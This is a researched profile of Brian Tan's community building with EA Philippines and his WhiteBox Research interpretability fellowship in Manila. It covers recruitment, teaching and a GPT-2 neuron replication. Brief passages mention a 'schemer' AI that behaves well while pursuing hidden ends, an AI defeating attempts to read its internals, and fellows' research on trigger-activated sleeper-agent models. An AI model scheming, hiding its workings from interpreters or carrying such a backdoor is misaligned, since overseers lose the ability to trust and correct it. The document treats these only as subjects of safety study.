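# Brian Tan on building AI safety talent in the Philippines and Southeast Asia

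## Starting an effective altruism community in Manila

Brian Tan is a Filipino organizer who co-founded EA Philippines, the country's effective altruism group, in 2018. In 2023, he co-founded WhiteBox Research, a Manila program that trained beginners to study the inner workings of AI models. He is now a headhunting product specialist at 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, where he helps organizations find people to work on making AI go well.

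Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members compare problems by asking how much harm each one does, how many people already work on it and how much extra effort would help. This leads many of them to focus on poverty and disease in poor countries, the treatment of farmed animals, and threats to human survival. Much of the movement's effort goes into community building, which means recruiting people, teaching them EA ideas and helping them put those ideas into practice, often by changing careers.

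AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. It includes both policy work and technical research. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of the technical research that studies a neural network's internal parts to work out what computations it performs. A training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until the output is good. Engineers do not write the rules the network follows, and nobody can read its numbers the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that represent a particular idea and the steps that lead from an input to an answer.

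### The first year

Tan discovered effective altruism (EA) through 80,000 Hours, where he now works. In 2017, he was helping to organize a career conference for Filipino students when a friend sent him a link to the 80,000 Hours website, and he read its whole career guide. In *How I learned about EA and how EA Philippines started*, Tan recalled that nobody he talked to then shared his interest, so he did little about it. In mid-2018, before his last year at the Ateneo de Manila University, he reread the guide and searched Facebook for a local EA group. He found none in August, but in October he found a page with about 40 likes.

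Kate Lupango, an accountant, had made the page that September. Jeffrey Escobal had answered her call for volunteers, and an organizer of the London group had put her in touch with Tanya Quijano, a Filipina who had gone to an EA event there. The four, including Tan, first met in November 2018 and agreed to found the group together. All were fairly new to the movement. Escobal stopped taking part after the first few events, and later accounts list only the other three as founders.

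They settled on monthly talks. According to the report on 2019 that Tan wrote for EA Philippines, a typical evening began with food and an icebreaker, followed by a talk of an hour or more, and ended with a founder's introduction to EA and time to mingle. Many speakers came from the Manila offices of development organizations such as Oxfam. The first year cost about $2,000. The group spent roughly $400 before it had any grant, then $1,600 of a $2,400 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which funds and supports EA groups. Some of the grant was left over because a co-working space gave the group a discount and two caterers supplied vegan food in return for Facebook posts.

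Facebook advertisements made it easy to fill events. Spending $20 to $40 brought in an extra 10 to 30 people per event, and Tan put the cost at $1 to $5 per attendee. One of the most successful advertisements was for an evening on AI safety and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The group spent $21 on the advertisement, more than 60 people registered and 37 came.

Keeping people was harder. By December 2019, 207 people had attended at least one event, and the average event drew about 20, only four of whom had been before. Tan sorted everyone in the group's records with a scheme borrowed from CEA. "Followers" had come at least once and found the ideas plausible but had little interest in going further. "Participants" had come more than once, understood the core ideas and wanted to continue, for example by agreeing to a follow-up talk. "Contributors" helped to run the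 group or its student chapter, or had attended many times. Only 19 people, about 9% of those who had attended, had become participants or contributors. Excluding the four people then running the group, the count was 15, or about 7%. Another 175 people had registered for an event but never came.

If every attendee had come through an advertisement, advertising would have cost only $11 to $55 for each of those 19 people. The greater burden was the organizers' time. They had put many evenings into running fifteen events in a year, on top of day jobs or studies, and most of that work went into audiences that did not come back.

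### From talks to courses and chapters

The founders planned to halve the number of events in 2020 and spend the time saved on individual members. They had held 22 one-on-one conversations in 2019, mostly about people's careers and interest in EA. In the annual report for 2020, Tan counted around 150, though he was unsure the count had been worth the trouble.

After the pandemic moved its activities online, the group ran a nine-week reading and discussion course from May to July 2020, modelled on one at Stanford. Organizers in the movement call this kind of course an introductory fellowship. Nineteen professionals and 12 students signed up, and 15 of the 31 graduated, which required attending four of eight meetings. Tan admitted that this was a low bar but called the course the group's best program so far. Several graduates went on to run student chapters, volunteer or start organizations,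 which the monthly talks had seldom led people to do.

Five students who had come to the group's events founded the first student chapter, EA Blue, at the Ateneo de Manila University in 2019. Another 60 signed up, but this was a poor guide to how many would take part, because students there join many organizations without meaning to be active in them. Most of the founders also had other commitments, and the chapter ran two events in its first school year. In the second school year, Tan and Quijano helped teach the chapter's own course, and Tan sat in on about 70% of the board's meetings. The chapter also had a new president, Kirsten Angeles, whom the founders had recruited from the summer reading group. Twenty of the 26 people who took the course finished it, and eight of them applied to help run the chapter.

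### The 2020 grant and its results

By then Tan was looking to leave his job as a product designer at First Circle, a company that lends to small businesses. In March 2020 he had stayed up until 5:30 a.m. to follow a San Francisco EA conference that had moved online, and afterward he wanted an EA career. A month later an organizer from India described plans to turn the Indian group into a professional one, and the Manila founders began drafting an application to CEA to fund salaries.

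Tan wrote in *How EA Philippines got a Community Building Grant* (2021) that he first put the chance of getting the grant at 20–30% and then lowered it to 10%. An organizer in France had told him that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) cared mainly about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Another contact thought that CEA favored groups in Western countries. No other group in Asia held such a grant.

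CEA approved the grant in August. Harri Besceli of CEA later told the founders why: their group was among the most successful in a developing country, their backgrounds complemented one another, and the grant was a valuable experiment that would help CEA learn whether to fund more groups in such countries. The founders had asked for six months of pay for the equivalent of 1.63 full-time jobs. They got twelve months of pay for the equivalent of one full-time job, at a higher hourly rate, with 0.61 for Tan, 0.23 for Lupango and 0.15 for Quijano. Tan tried to keep working at First Circle three days a week, but after six weeks he found that he was close to burning out, and he left the company in December 2020. CEA raised his share to full time in March 2021 and later extended the grant to the end of January 2022.

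In *EA Philippines' achievements during our Community Building Grant* (2022), Tan estimated that the group ended the grant period with 168 active members, 3.6 times as many as in October 2020. It held no in-person events in that time. By the end, it had chapters at the country's three top universities, and 126 people had graduated from five introductory fellowships. Three members, including Lupango, had used $64,000 from another EA fund to start Animal Empathy Philippines, a separate organization that builds a community of animal advocates.

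These are the group's own figures, written up for its funder, and they define "active member" generously as anyone who had spent at least ten hours in the past year on any activity of EA Philippines or its chapters. The meetings and readings of one introductory course take at least that long. Four of the five courses, with 106 graduates in total, fell roughly within that year, so much of the growth in members came from more people taking a first course. Tan credited the student chapters and their fellowships for most of the growth. Three quarters of the members were university students.

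In a later breakdown of the same 168 people, EA Philippines still put most of them, 119, in the lowest category, which requires at least ten hours of exposure to EA ideas. Only 20 were in the two categories that require at least 100 hours. It counted three as "highly engaged", CEA's term for someone who has taken significant action based on a solid understanding of EA. Tan's report had already counted two of the paid organizers as highly engaged.

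The group's effect on people's careers is harder to establish. When EA Philippines surveyed its more engaged members in November 2020, 34 replied. Nineteen reported a slight change of career or career plan, seven a significant one and two a complete one. Tan warned that some of these changes would have happened anyway, and that others might do no extra good. He also cautioned that none of the new organizations had yet improved the lives of people or animals cost-effectively, and that any of them might fail to. The firmest evidence comes from individual histories. Marifel Geronimo, for instance, joined the 2020 reading group, then volunteered, and in December 2021 left a job at the government's economic planning agency to co-found Animal Empathy Philippines.

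### Organizing outside the rich English-speaking world

Some people at the first events saw EA as a Western idea. It seemed to ask Filipinos to help the world, or poorer countries, when they thought a "Third World" country should address its own problems first. In 2019 the founders hoped to change these people's minds. By 2022 they had adapted considerably to their members' views, and gave more attention than groups abroad did to farmed animals, health and mental health, where they thought Filipinos had an advantage. Tan researched local careers for a similar reason. 80,000 Hours wrote mainly for readers in rich, English-speaking countries, and most members could not enter the careers it recommended without studying or working abroad.

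Attendees also kept asking which Philippine charities they should support. The founders at first declined to research this because doing it properly would be so difficult. In June 2020 Quijano and Tan began the research with three volunteers, drawing on existing work by foreign evaluators, and they had most of a list by March 2021. They were not confident enough in it to promote it widely. Although attendees had asked about charities often, a short public campaign for one charity produced two donors that the founders could trace, one person and one organization, and both gave small amounts.

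Tan concluded from EA Blue's slow start that student leaders need strong commitment of their own and close guidance from older organizers. The founding of the chapter at the University of the Philippines fits this conclusion. Shen Javier, a student who wanted to start the chapter, got help with finding board members, a faculty adviser and a constitution. Tan estimated a 75% chance that the chapter would not have existed without that help. Completion rates support the conclusion less clearly. In classes the founders taught and organized closely, 77% and 78% of students finished, compared with 100%, 59% and 55% in classes where the founders were less involved. The two lowest rates came from the largest classes, so class size may explain them just as well as the lack of close guidance.

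The group never solved the problem of succession. Early in 2020, a commenter on Tan's first annual report asked whether he had found anyone to take over, and he replied that there were no clear candidates. In the November survey, two people said they would lead the group alone if the founders left, and 13 said they would do it with a co-organizer. When CEA offered Tan a job in late 2021, he and his colleagues held a private hiring round and chose Elmerei Cuevas and Raymund Bermejo, who had both already volunteered as discussion leaders. The handover came with a new grant of $89,350 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a fund for community building. This handover worked, but later ones went less well.

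### The small place of AI safety

Little of this had to do with AI. In the 2020 survey, 71% of respondents said the EA movement should prioritize climate change. Better decision-making and global health tied for second, followed by mental health. The summer reading group spent half of one session on AI safety and the other half on climate change. Twelve people came, the fewest of any week, although attendance had been falling since the start. In its plans for the year from March 2022, EA Philippines named farmed animals, health and mental health as local priorities and did not mention AI safety.

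In April 2020 Tan drafted an article on whether Filipinos could help with AI safety and concluded that the group should not recommend it as a career. He reasoned that a researcher would need a doctorate from a top university abroad, and he had not heard of any Filipino with one in computer science. By October he had found three on LinkedIn who had such a degree or were working towards one. In *Feedback request on EA Philippines career advice research* (2020), he now thought that the path was open to "a select few". He asked readers whether someone unable or unwilling to leave the Philippines could contribute at all. Ryan Carey, who commented on the draft, thought it possible but hard, because such a person would need remote work for a startup or a long-term university job. Carey added that most people outside the English-speaking world and the European Union were in the same position, and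 suggested writing for all of them.

Two student interns then wrote reports, one on how Filipinos could get a doctorate in computer science abroad and one on what five Filipinos in the field thought about AI safety. They finished both in August 2021. The group published neither during the grant, and Tan later wondered whether supervising the interns had been a good use of his time. Tan also wrote case studies of 12 members for CEA. One of them, a mathematics student named David, wrote the report on doctorates and was aiming for a career in technical AI safety. He had planned to go into finance or technology until he took EA Blue's course. Another member had considered AI research but had become a software developer at Microsoft. Most of the rest worked on animal welfare, health or community building.

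EA Taft, the chapter at De La Salle University, was the weakest of the three and had stopped organizing by the end of 2022. But a student there, Kriz Tahimic, had set up an AI safety discussion group on his own initiative. He later became one of Tan's two co-founders at WhiteBox.

### CEA, and the group after Tan

Tan began at CEA in December 2021 as a half-time contractor supporting EA groups, and moved to full time during 2022. He held the job for two years, and his work included handling requests for small amounts of funding like those that had paid for his own first events. His role at EA Philippines shrank to advising for about four hours a week.

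While he was there, CEA ran a census of EA groups in December 2022, and 650 organizers from 337 groups answered. About half of the active groups were at universities. Asia had 33, of which 13 had started that year, so EA Philippines was by then relatively old for the region. The median group had six members who had spent 100 hours on EA and taken some significant action. EA Philippines counted more than 50 people in its own roughly similar categories that month, although a national group with several chapters has more people to draw from than most. It also had paid staff, as did all 13 of the groups with the most engaged members, though CEA noted that funding might be a result of engagement as well as a cause.

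EA Philippines reported having 280 members at the end of 2022, but this total seems to count its eight most engaged people twice. Without the double counting, it would be 272. Only 57 of the 274 people who had taken an introductory course since the group began had gone on to another organized program.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and EA funders then had less to give. EA Philippines wrote in a 2024 appeal for donations that the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it six months of support in 2023, then two more months of funding to close out the grant. The fund said it was short of money and had not evaluated the group's work in depth, so its decision to end support is weak evidence about the quality of that work. Cuevas's team left at the end of November.

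The next executive director, Mark Romero, resigned in January 2024, within weeks of starting. The board thought another search would take too long and attract too few candidates, so it asked his two half-time deputies, Sam Ackary and Zian Bonoan, to lead the group together. In a May 2025 review, EA Philippines said it had lost three to four months to the change and should have had a succession plan. It also said that the directors had concentrated on a few committed members, that growth had stalled, and that newcomers were harder to interest than before the pandemic and the collapse of FTX.

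The group was smaller but solvent. According to a companion report by EA Philippines, the group raised about $53,500 in the year to March 2025 and spent half of it. Thirty-four people joined its introductory course, and ten social events drew an average of 13 people, compared with about 20 at its talks in 2019. The group supported a new group in Davao, in the south of the country, and scheduled its first national summit for 27 September 2025 in Makati, part of Metro Manila. The report listed Lupango as a board member but not Tan, who had been on the board in March 2024. It is the latest full account of the group's work, and it is uncertain how the group has fared in 2026.

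## Deciding whether to train AI safety researchers in Southeast Asia

In 2020, Tan asked whether someone who could not leave the Philippines could contribute to technical AI safety. In August 2023, he founded WhiteBox Research with Clark Urzo and Kriz Tahimic to train such people. He was still a contractor at CEA and was looking for a way into AI safety work.

The three set out their plan in WhiteBox Research's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* (2023), a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects publicly raise charitable money. They asked for funding for 1.9 full-time equivalents (FTE), with 0.8 for Urzo, 0.7 for Tan and 0.4 for Tahimic.

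Urzo was to lead the training. He did part-time research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He had also attended online workshops run by MATS, a leading fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Before that he had worked as a machine learning engineer and co-founded a virtual reality company. Tahimic, a fourth-year computer science student, would share the teaching and curriculum design. Tan took on marketing, operations and project management. He had modest technical knowledge, having read most of the first three weeks of an alignment course, and was starting on the prerequisites for interpretability. Tahimic left in spring 2024 because of health problems, and Kyle Reynoso, a machine learning engineer who had joined as a teaching assistant, took over more of the work.

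The founders expected to spend about 70% of their time finding and training people, 20% on improving their own skills, and 10% on anything else that served their long-term goal. That goal was a "thriving alignment hub in Southeast Asia" to complement London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers work. In the first nine months, they wanted to produce at least three people who could do serious interpretability research, for example by winning a place at MATS.

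### The case for the region

Tan's longest published arguments for the program appear to be in its funding proposals, which each give the case for Southeast Asia in only a few sentences. In the 2024 proposal, WhiteBox Research began by citing the region's population of about 700 million and its "high geopolitical relevance".

The population figure does little to support the team's first program. The first two rounds were part-time and in person, so only people in or near Manila could easily join. The team hoped to open a third round to the whole region in June 2025 and fly people in for a full-time bootcamp of two to four weeks. Until then, the case for the program depended on how many people around Manila could become researchers but would not without it.

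The founders did not explain the geopolitical point. Ryan Carey had given one version of it in a comment on Tan's 2020 request for feedback. The Philippines is close to China and belongs to ASEAN, a bloc of Southeast Asian countries that Carey considered somewhat neutral. Filipinos might therefore help build trade, aid and treaty links that lower the risk of a war between the United States and China, and with it the risk of a technological arms race. This is a reason to train diplomats, but it does not show that the region needs interpretability researchers. Carey also doubted that AI policy work in the Philippines was very important, because so little AI research happened there.

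In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon made a more direct argument for local expertise. They argued that Southeast Asian countries are still left out of critical discussions of AI governance and should build their own capacity for AI research and development. This supports training researchers in the region, although the benefit they had in mind was stronger regional safety and governance work, not a supply of staff for research groups abroad.

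The WhiteBox team's second premise was that talent in the region was going to waste because "barely any" other programs there taught AI safety. Tan knew of at least 12 people in EA Philippines with a strong interest in AI risks, including his two co-founders. Tahimic had run reading groups and spoken to people individually about the subject. He reported that more than ten of them were looking to volunteer in the field and that three had taken significant steps, including one who planned to do a doctorate focused on AI safety. These numbers are small and measure interest, which is easier to find than research ability, but they came from a group that had given AI safety little attention.

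The founders also thought that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find it costly or difficult to move to Berkeley or London, or even to visit. Manila, by contrast, had furnished one-bedroom apartments for $250 to $400 a month, an English-speaking population and lax visa requirements. In 2024 they added that it also had an active EA community.

### Local talent and foreign researchers

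The founders used these facts to argue that the region has capable people whom the field is missing, and that researchers from elsewhere would come to Manila because their money would last longer there. These two claims need different evidence. In 2023 the founders proposed the city as a base for researchers who wanted to work "for far longer with the same amount of funding" and as an alternative for those who could not afford London or Berkeley.

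Cheap rent and easy visas matter most for the second claim. Students who already live in Manila do not need visas, and many already have housing. Low costs help a local program pay its staff and rent rooms, but they are not evidence that the talent exists. A training program is a reasonable way to test whether it does, because it shows how many local people apply and how far they get.

The plan did not include a comparable test of whether foreigners would come. None of its milestones involved attracting a researcher from abroad, and the team had only a tenth of its time for work outside training and study. By 2024 the founders had dropped the argument about making a researcher's funding last longer, and instead cited the same low costs and visa rules as reasons to build a community in Manila. In his progress updates on Manifund, Tan mentioned no foreign researcher who had moved to Manila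 to save money. WhiteBox did not test the claim, though it may still be true.

### Why interpretability

The founders chose to teach only mechanistic interpretability. They called it an important part of AI safety research and thought its "tight feedback loops" made it unusually accessible. A beginner can take a small language model, guess that one part of it helps to predict a particular word, switch that part off and immediately see whether the prediction changes. In many other kinds of safety work, it takes longer to find out whether an idea was good.

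Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, has made the same case. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he described the subject as "learnable on your own with short feedback loops and modest compute", and advised beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics before trying projects of one to five days. Nanda recruits people to the field, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but he has taught many newcomers. If people can learn interpretability alone, as he suggests, WhiteBox's program needs to offer something they would otherwise lack, such as structure, company, feedback or introductions.

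The team's second reason was that it wanted to specialize. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals covered many topics, and the founders thought that a group focused on one narrow area might produce better researchers for less money. The only earlier example they knew of in interpretability was REMIX, a program at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. But specializing made the program more dependent on demand for one kind of researcher. The team had begun to hedge by mid-2024, when it wrote that it might also train people in evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave) because demand for that work was high.

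The founders described their research material as highly neglected, meaning the problems on Nanda's list of 200 small open questions, not the whole field of interpretability. Gaurav Yadav, an EA community organizer who commented on the 2023 proposal, responded that he thought interpretability was already "slightly saturated", though he was only 60% confident. The team's reply, which Tan said Urzo had mainly written, did not address crowding.

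The founders could have answered that the problems were mainly for practice. They had conceded in the proposal that the problems were not necessarily the most important in interpretability, and Tan later wrote that the team was not betting that they were vital to alignment. Crowding does not make an exercise less instructive, though it matters more once trainees finish and start competing for jobs.

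### A new hub or a ticket to Berkeley

Yadav expected the team to carry out its plans because he had seen how active Tan was among EA organizers. He also thought another hub might be useful, but he was unsure whether people interested in alignment would gain more from visiting Berkeley than from going to a new hub.

Urzo and his colleagues agreed that a visit was valuable for anyone with the means, but said that many people in Southeast Asia lacked the means, especially when funding was scarce, and that the field should have hubs in several regions. They did not estimate how many people lacked the means, or what a visit would cost compared with training someone in Manila.

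Money is now less of an obstacle for people who get into a top program. MATS offered fellows in its autumn 2026 program, based mainly in Berkeley and London, $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and it considered remote participation for exceptional candidates. Visas can still keep people out, and beginners have to become good enough to be chosen. WhiteBox could help beginners improve, and its founders counted a place at MATS as a success. They were therefore preparing people for the existing hubs while hoping to build a new one, which would become harder with every graduate who left for good.

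Renan Araujo, who had spent a year and a half looking for talent in Brazil through a project called Condor Camp, gave WhiteBox $12,000 from money he was distributing through Manifund. He worried that the team would not find enough talented people and that the same money might do more near an existing hub. But the field had tried few such programs, and he thought the lessons alone would be worth the grant. Many talented people could not get to the main hubs, for example because of visas, so there might be easy gains that nobody had looked for.

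This is a good argument for a small pilot. It holds whether or not WhiteBox is better value than a program in Berkeley, as long as the result is uncertain and the team reports it honestly. The argument weakens with each further grant, because later funders already have results to judge.

### The risk of helping AI capabilities

The skills that WhiteBox taught can also be used to make AI more powerful. Understanding how a model works may help an engineer make it safer or more capable, and graduates can take their training to any employer. Araujo worried that the first program of its kind in the region might create enthusiasm for building AI instead of making it safe. He decided that the team was aware enough of this danger, and that AI was already so well known that one small program would add little to the excitement.

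The founders planned a policy on handling dangerous information and said they would expel people who broke it repeatedly. They also refused to support anyone seeking work on capabilities, or a job unrelated to safety at a top AI lab. Beyond that, they relied on persuasion, because they believed an open community would reason better than one that imposed beliefs, and that people suited to alignment research would eventually accept the arguments for safety.

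Refusing to write a reference does not stop a skilled graduate from taking a job, and the team offered no evidence that persuasion would work. Araujo's point about scale is more convincing. WhiteBox planned a first group of 10 to 15 trainees, most of them beginners, so it was unlikely to change the pace of AI development much in either direction.

### Other programs in the region

The description "barely any" programs, fair in 2024, is out of date because the Philippines has since gained groups that mostly approach AI safety through governance. At the University of the Philippines, AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk* featured Reynoso, by then a former learning director of WhiteBox. The organizers argued that the country does not control how the AI systems it imports are trained, yet has to live with biased hiring tools, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses local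 context. They based their case on the Philippines' own needs, while WhiteBox started from what Filipinos could contribute to a research field based elsewhere.

The new group says it wants to train people for both alignment research and governance, but its first accelerator was about governance. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), one project examined how language models answer questions about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte and whether the answers change with the wording and language of the prompt. Another held workshops with outsourcing workers about how AI affects their workflows, productivity targets and monitoring. A third studied how countries that mostly use foreign AI could turn safety principles into law. All three use local knowledge, which gives researchers in Manila an advantage they lack in interpretability.

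AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit that trains people and holds discussions across Asia, also focuses on policy. WhiteBox and a Philippine government institute supported its online Manila roundtable in October 2024 (DOST-ASTI, *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable*, 2024). More recently, it advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for an AI governance training manager to work remotely from an ASEAN country.

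Technical work has concentrated in Singapore. Its government-backed AI safety institute is linked to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The centre has a $50 million grant, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. Clement Neo, who mentored WhiteBox fellows in 2024, had joined the institute by September 2025, when he gave a talk on interpretability to NTU students (NTU, *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo*, 2025). The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened as a shared office and event space, then announced a residential fellowship for September to December 2026. The fellowship offered 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, housing, travel and up to 30,000 US dollars of computing per project, according to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*.

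FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, chose Singapore for its first foreign office in 2026. In FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026), its chief growth officer, Edward Yee, attributed the choice to the city's technical ambition, institutions and commitment to responsible AI. Singapore is far more expensive than Manila. Singapore's growth as a hub suggests that the founders were right to expect one in Southeast Asia but overestimated the appeal of low living costs. Government money, universities and established employers seem to have mattered more.

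Singapore's programs do not fully replace what WhiteBox offered. The SASH fellowship is full-time and meant for people with a record of strong technical work, which a 21-year-old student in Manila is unlikely to have. Free, part-time technical training for beginners is still much harder to find in the region than policy courses or programs for experienced researchers.

### Demand for interpretability researchers

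Yadav's doubt about crowding looks stronger now than it did in 2023. MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in its January to March 2025 program, which had about 80 fellows, and increased the share of evaluations and of research on overseeing and controlling AI systems.

Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd report in *MATS mentor selection* that 87 researchers applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows between them. MATS relied mainly on ratings by outside advisers and used some of the remaining places to widen the range of research. Relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied were selected. Interpretability's share fell less when measured by fellows than by mentors, so MATS was cutting back a popular subject, not judging that it had failed.

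Some employers still want these skills. In 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, advertised fellowships for people early or midway in their careers, with a chance of a permanent job. Fellows had to work full time in its San Francisco office, so the fellowships were of little use to people who could not leave Manila.

The wider job market is less encouraging for beginners. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Weronika Zurek analyzed AI safety vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Research was the most common skill, listed in 43% of the postings, yet she concluded that training programs seemed too focused on producing researchers and neglected skills such as information security. Her data do not separate interpretability from other research, and many jobs never appear on the board.

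In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that many talented juniors were entering the field, but organizations had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore preferred people who could work almost independently, and they expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. This weakens the case for WhiteBox even if Manila has plenty of talent, since the beginners it trains would join many others already competing for limited supervision.

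The same interviews also suggest how a regional program could help. Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew. A student in Manila is unlikely to know such a researcher. WhiteBox could introduce its fellows to mentors abroad, but this would take up the time of people the field is short of.

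## Selecting and training fellows at WhiteBox Research

WhiteBox ran its first program, a free five-month fellowship, in Manila from February to August 2024. It began with about two months of training (the Trials Phase), followed by three months of guided research (the Proving Ground Phase). The founders' looser plan from 2023 was to train 10 to 15 people for eight weeks, enter them in a hackathon, and then work on open research problems in short sprints.

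### Recruiting and choosing beginners

The founders believed the project depended most on the people they started with. They feared that fewer than ten reasonably talented people would join, or that no more than five would finish, so they spent about a month on marketing and community building, including an online discussion on career planning in the age of AI. About 27 people came, and four of them later won places. That is a good result for one event, though some of the four might have applied anyway.

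Fifty-three people applied and 13 got in, slightly more than the team's targets of 50 and 12. Applicants had to do a good deal of work before admission, unlike attendees of the open talks that EA Philippines held in 2019.

Applicants first solved Bongard problems, visual puzzles with two groups of six drawings. Every drawing in one group follows a rule that every drawing in the other breaks, and the solver has to work out the rule. The puzzles require no programming knowledge, but they resemble a common task in interpretability, where a researcher looks at the text passages that most strongly activate a neuron and guesses what they have in common.

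The first stage also had essay questions about two posts on alignment. In one, the researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three kinds of AI model: a "saint" that shares its makers' goals, a "sycophant" that seeks their approval, and a "schemer" that behaves well while pursuing its own ends. In the other, Lee Sharkey, who later became a WhiteBox adviser, discusses how an AI system might defeat attempts to read its internal workings. The essays showed whether applicants could follow an unfamiliar argument about AI risk, but were a weaker test of whether they cared about that risk.

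The second stage was a set of coding problems that were tricky even with GPT-4's help. The last was an unstructured interview in the style of *Conversations with Tyler*, a podcast in which the economist Tyler Cowen questions guests on a wide range of subjects. Such an interview can reveal curiosity and quick thinking, but it is hard to compare applicants who answer different questions.

In 2023 the founders had meant to select for motivation first and ability second, but their selection process tested ability from the start. The 13 fellows were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. They included a silver medalist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old who had raised money for a startup, and a fluent speaker of Lojban, an invented language based on logic.

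WhiteBox Research preferred inexperienced people with high potential, and turned down some applicants who knew more about machine learning than those it accepted. As a result, it had to spend more time on teaching. In March 2024 it expected to cover more of the prerequisites than programs such as ARENA, a London course in the engineering skills for alignment research. Fellows might not get far into interpretability, the program's specialty, until the research phase in June.

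Free technical training also attracts people who mainly want to learn machine learning. Chris Leong, the founder of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, raised this problem in a comment on Manifund's *Research Engineering Camp for Alignment Practitioners (RECAP)*, a proposal for a bootcamp in Singapore. Leong doubted that an intensive course would give people enough time to rethink their worldview, and wanted organizers to filter for interest in safety beforehand. WhiteBox faced the same risk, though it had more time to persuade its fellows because it saw them every week for months.

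### The Trials Phase

Training ran for 11 weeks, from February 24 to May 11, instead of the eight originally planned. Fellows were to spend 10 to 15 hours a week on it, including eight hours together in person on Saturdays. The team also took the group on a two-night retreat.

The founders chose a "flipped classroom", in which students study the material before class and use class time for exercises. They combined it with mastery learning, in which students master one unit before starting the next. This suited a small staff because the teachers could prepare or collect the material once and then concentrate on helping students who were stuck.

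Fellows submitted their exercises through GitHub Classroom, which distributes and collects programming assignments, and nbgrader, which can test and grade students' code. By March the team had made submissions and feedback smoother, but the process was still too slow. In mid-2024 the team planned to rework the exercises and automate their checking for the next cohort.

Tahimic left during the Trials Phase, so the team extended Reynoso's contract to August on a half-time basis. Reynoso also worked at an Australian startup. Like Tahimic, he had been an officer in a student EA chapter, so Tan's earlier community building had produced some of the program's teachers as well as some of the interest in it.

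Near the end of the phase, the fellows held a two-day hackathon. Working in groups, they tried interpretability research and learned to use TransformerLens, Nanda's software for examining language models. They did not use this central tool until then, which fits the team's warning about prerequisites.

### Has, have and the "an" neuron

The winning group borrowed its method from *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a write-up of research that had itself begun in a 48-hour hackathon. Clement Neo had posted the original entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*. Neo and his team wanted to know how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, but the model produces only one word at a time.

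They first found a prompt about picking an apple for which GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred "a". They then used activation patching, which meant saving the model's internal activity from the apple prompt, running the lemon prompt, and replacing one piece of its activity at a time with the saved version. If a replacement pushed the model back toward "an", that piece probably mattered to the choice.

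The researchers narrowed their search to layer 31 of the network and then to a single neuron in it. Patching the whole layer restored 49% of the original difference between the model's scores for "an" and "a", and patching only that neuron restored 50%. Because this result came from one pair of prompts, they also ran about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an", though the match was imperfect and other neurons may also contribute.

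WhiteBox's winning group replicated this work and used the same methods to look for the parts of the model that predict "has" or "have". Patching suits this question because a researcher can write two nearly identical prompts, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and know which verb should follow each. The group titled its report *We has an neuron*.

This was a sensible project for two days because the fellows had a worked example with public code and could tell whether their version behaved as expected. It showed that beginners could apply a published technique to a related question, though choosing a good question without an example to follow is a separate skill. For the research phase, the team later decided that a fellow's work on an open problem had to be at least as rigorous as the original post to count as "substantial progress."

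### The Proving Ground Phase

Ten of the 13 fellows went on to the research phase, which ran from June 1 to August 31. Six worked alone, each on an open problem from Nanda's list. Two interned at Apart Research, an AI safety organization, on a project that evaluated whether AI could contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks. The other two studied sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off harmful behavior. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's tangled internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once.

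*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is written mainly for newcomers, with problems graded by difficulty. Nanda guessed that a prepared beginner could do the easiest in a few days to two weeks, that the next grade would take at least several weeks, and that harder ones could fill a two- or three-month internship. WhiteBox's fellows worked 10 to 15 hours a week, for a total of about three to five full-time weeks, so the easier grades were the realistic ones. Nanda thought a failed project was "still a big win" if the person learned from it.

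The WhiteBox team used the problems in the same spirit and did not expect immediately useful research from people so new to the field. A beginner working on a specific question has to write code, test a guess and find out what they do not understand. The fellows' progress would also be an early sign of whether they could contribute later.

On July 19, 2024, halfway through the phase, Nanda added a note to the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. This matters little for practice, but more for a fellow who hopes to impress an employer or mentor with the finished work. The pair studying sleeper agents had the more current project.

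The team allowed other projects if they gave practice in the fundamentals of interpretability and fellows could finish them by the end of August. The cybersecurity project met the first condition only loosely, since evaluators usually test what a model can do without looking inside it, but it gave two fellows experience in an established research group.

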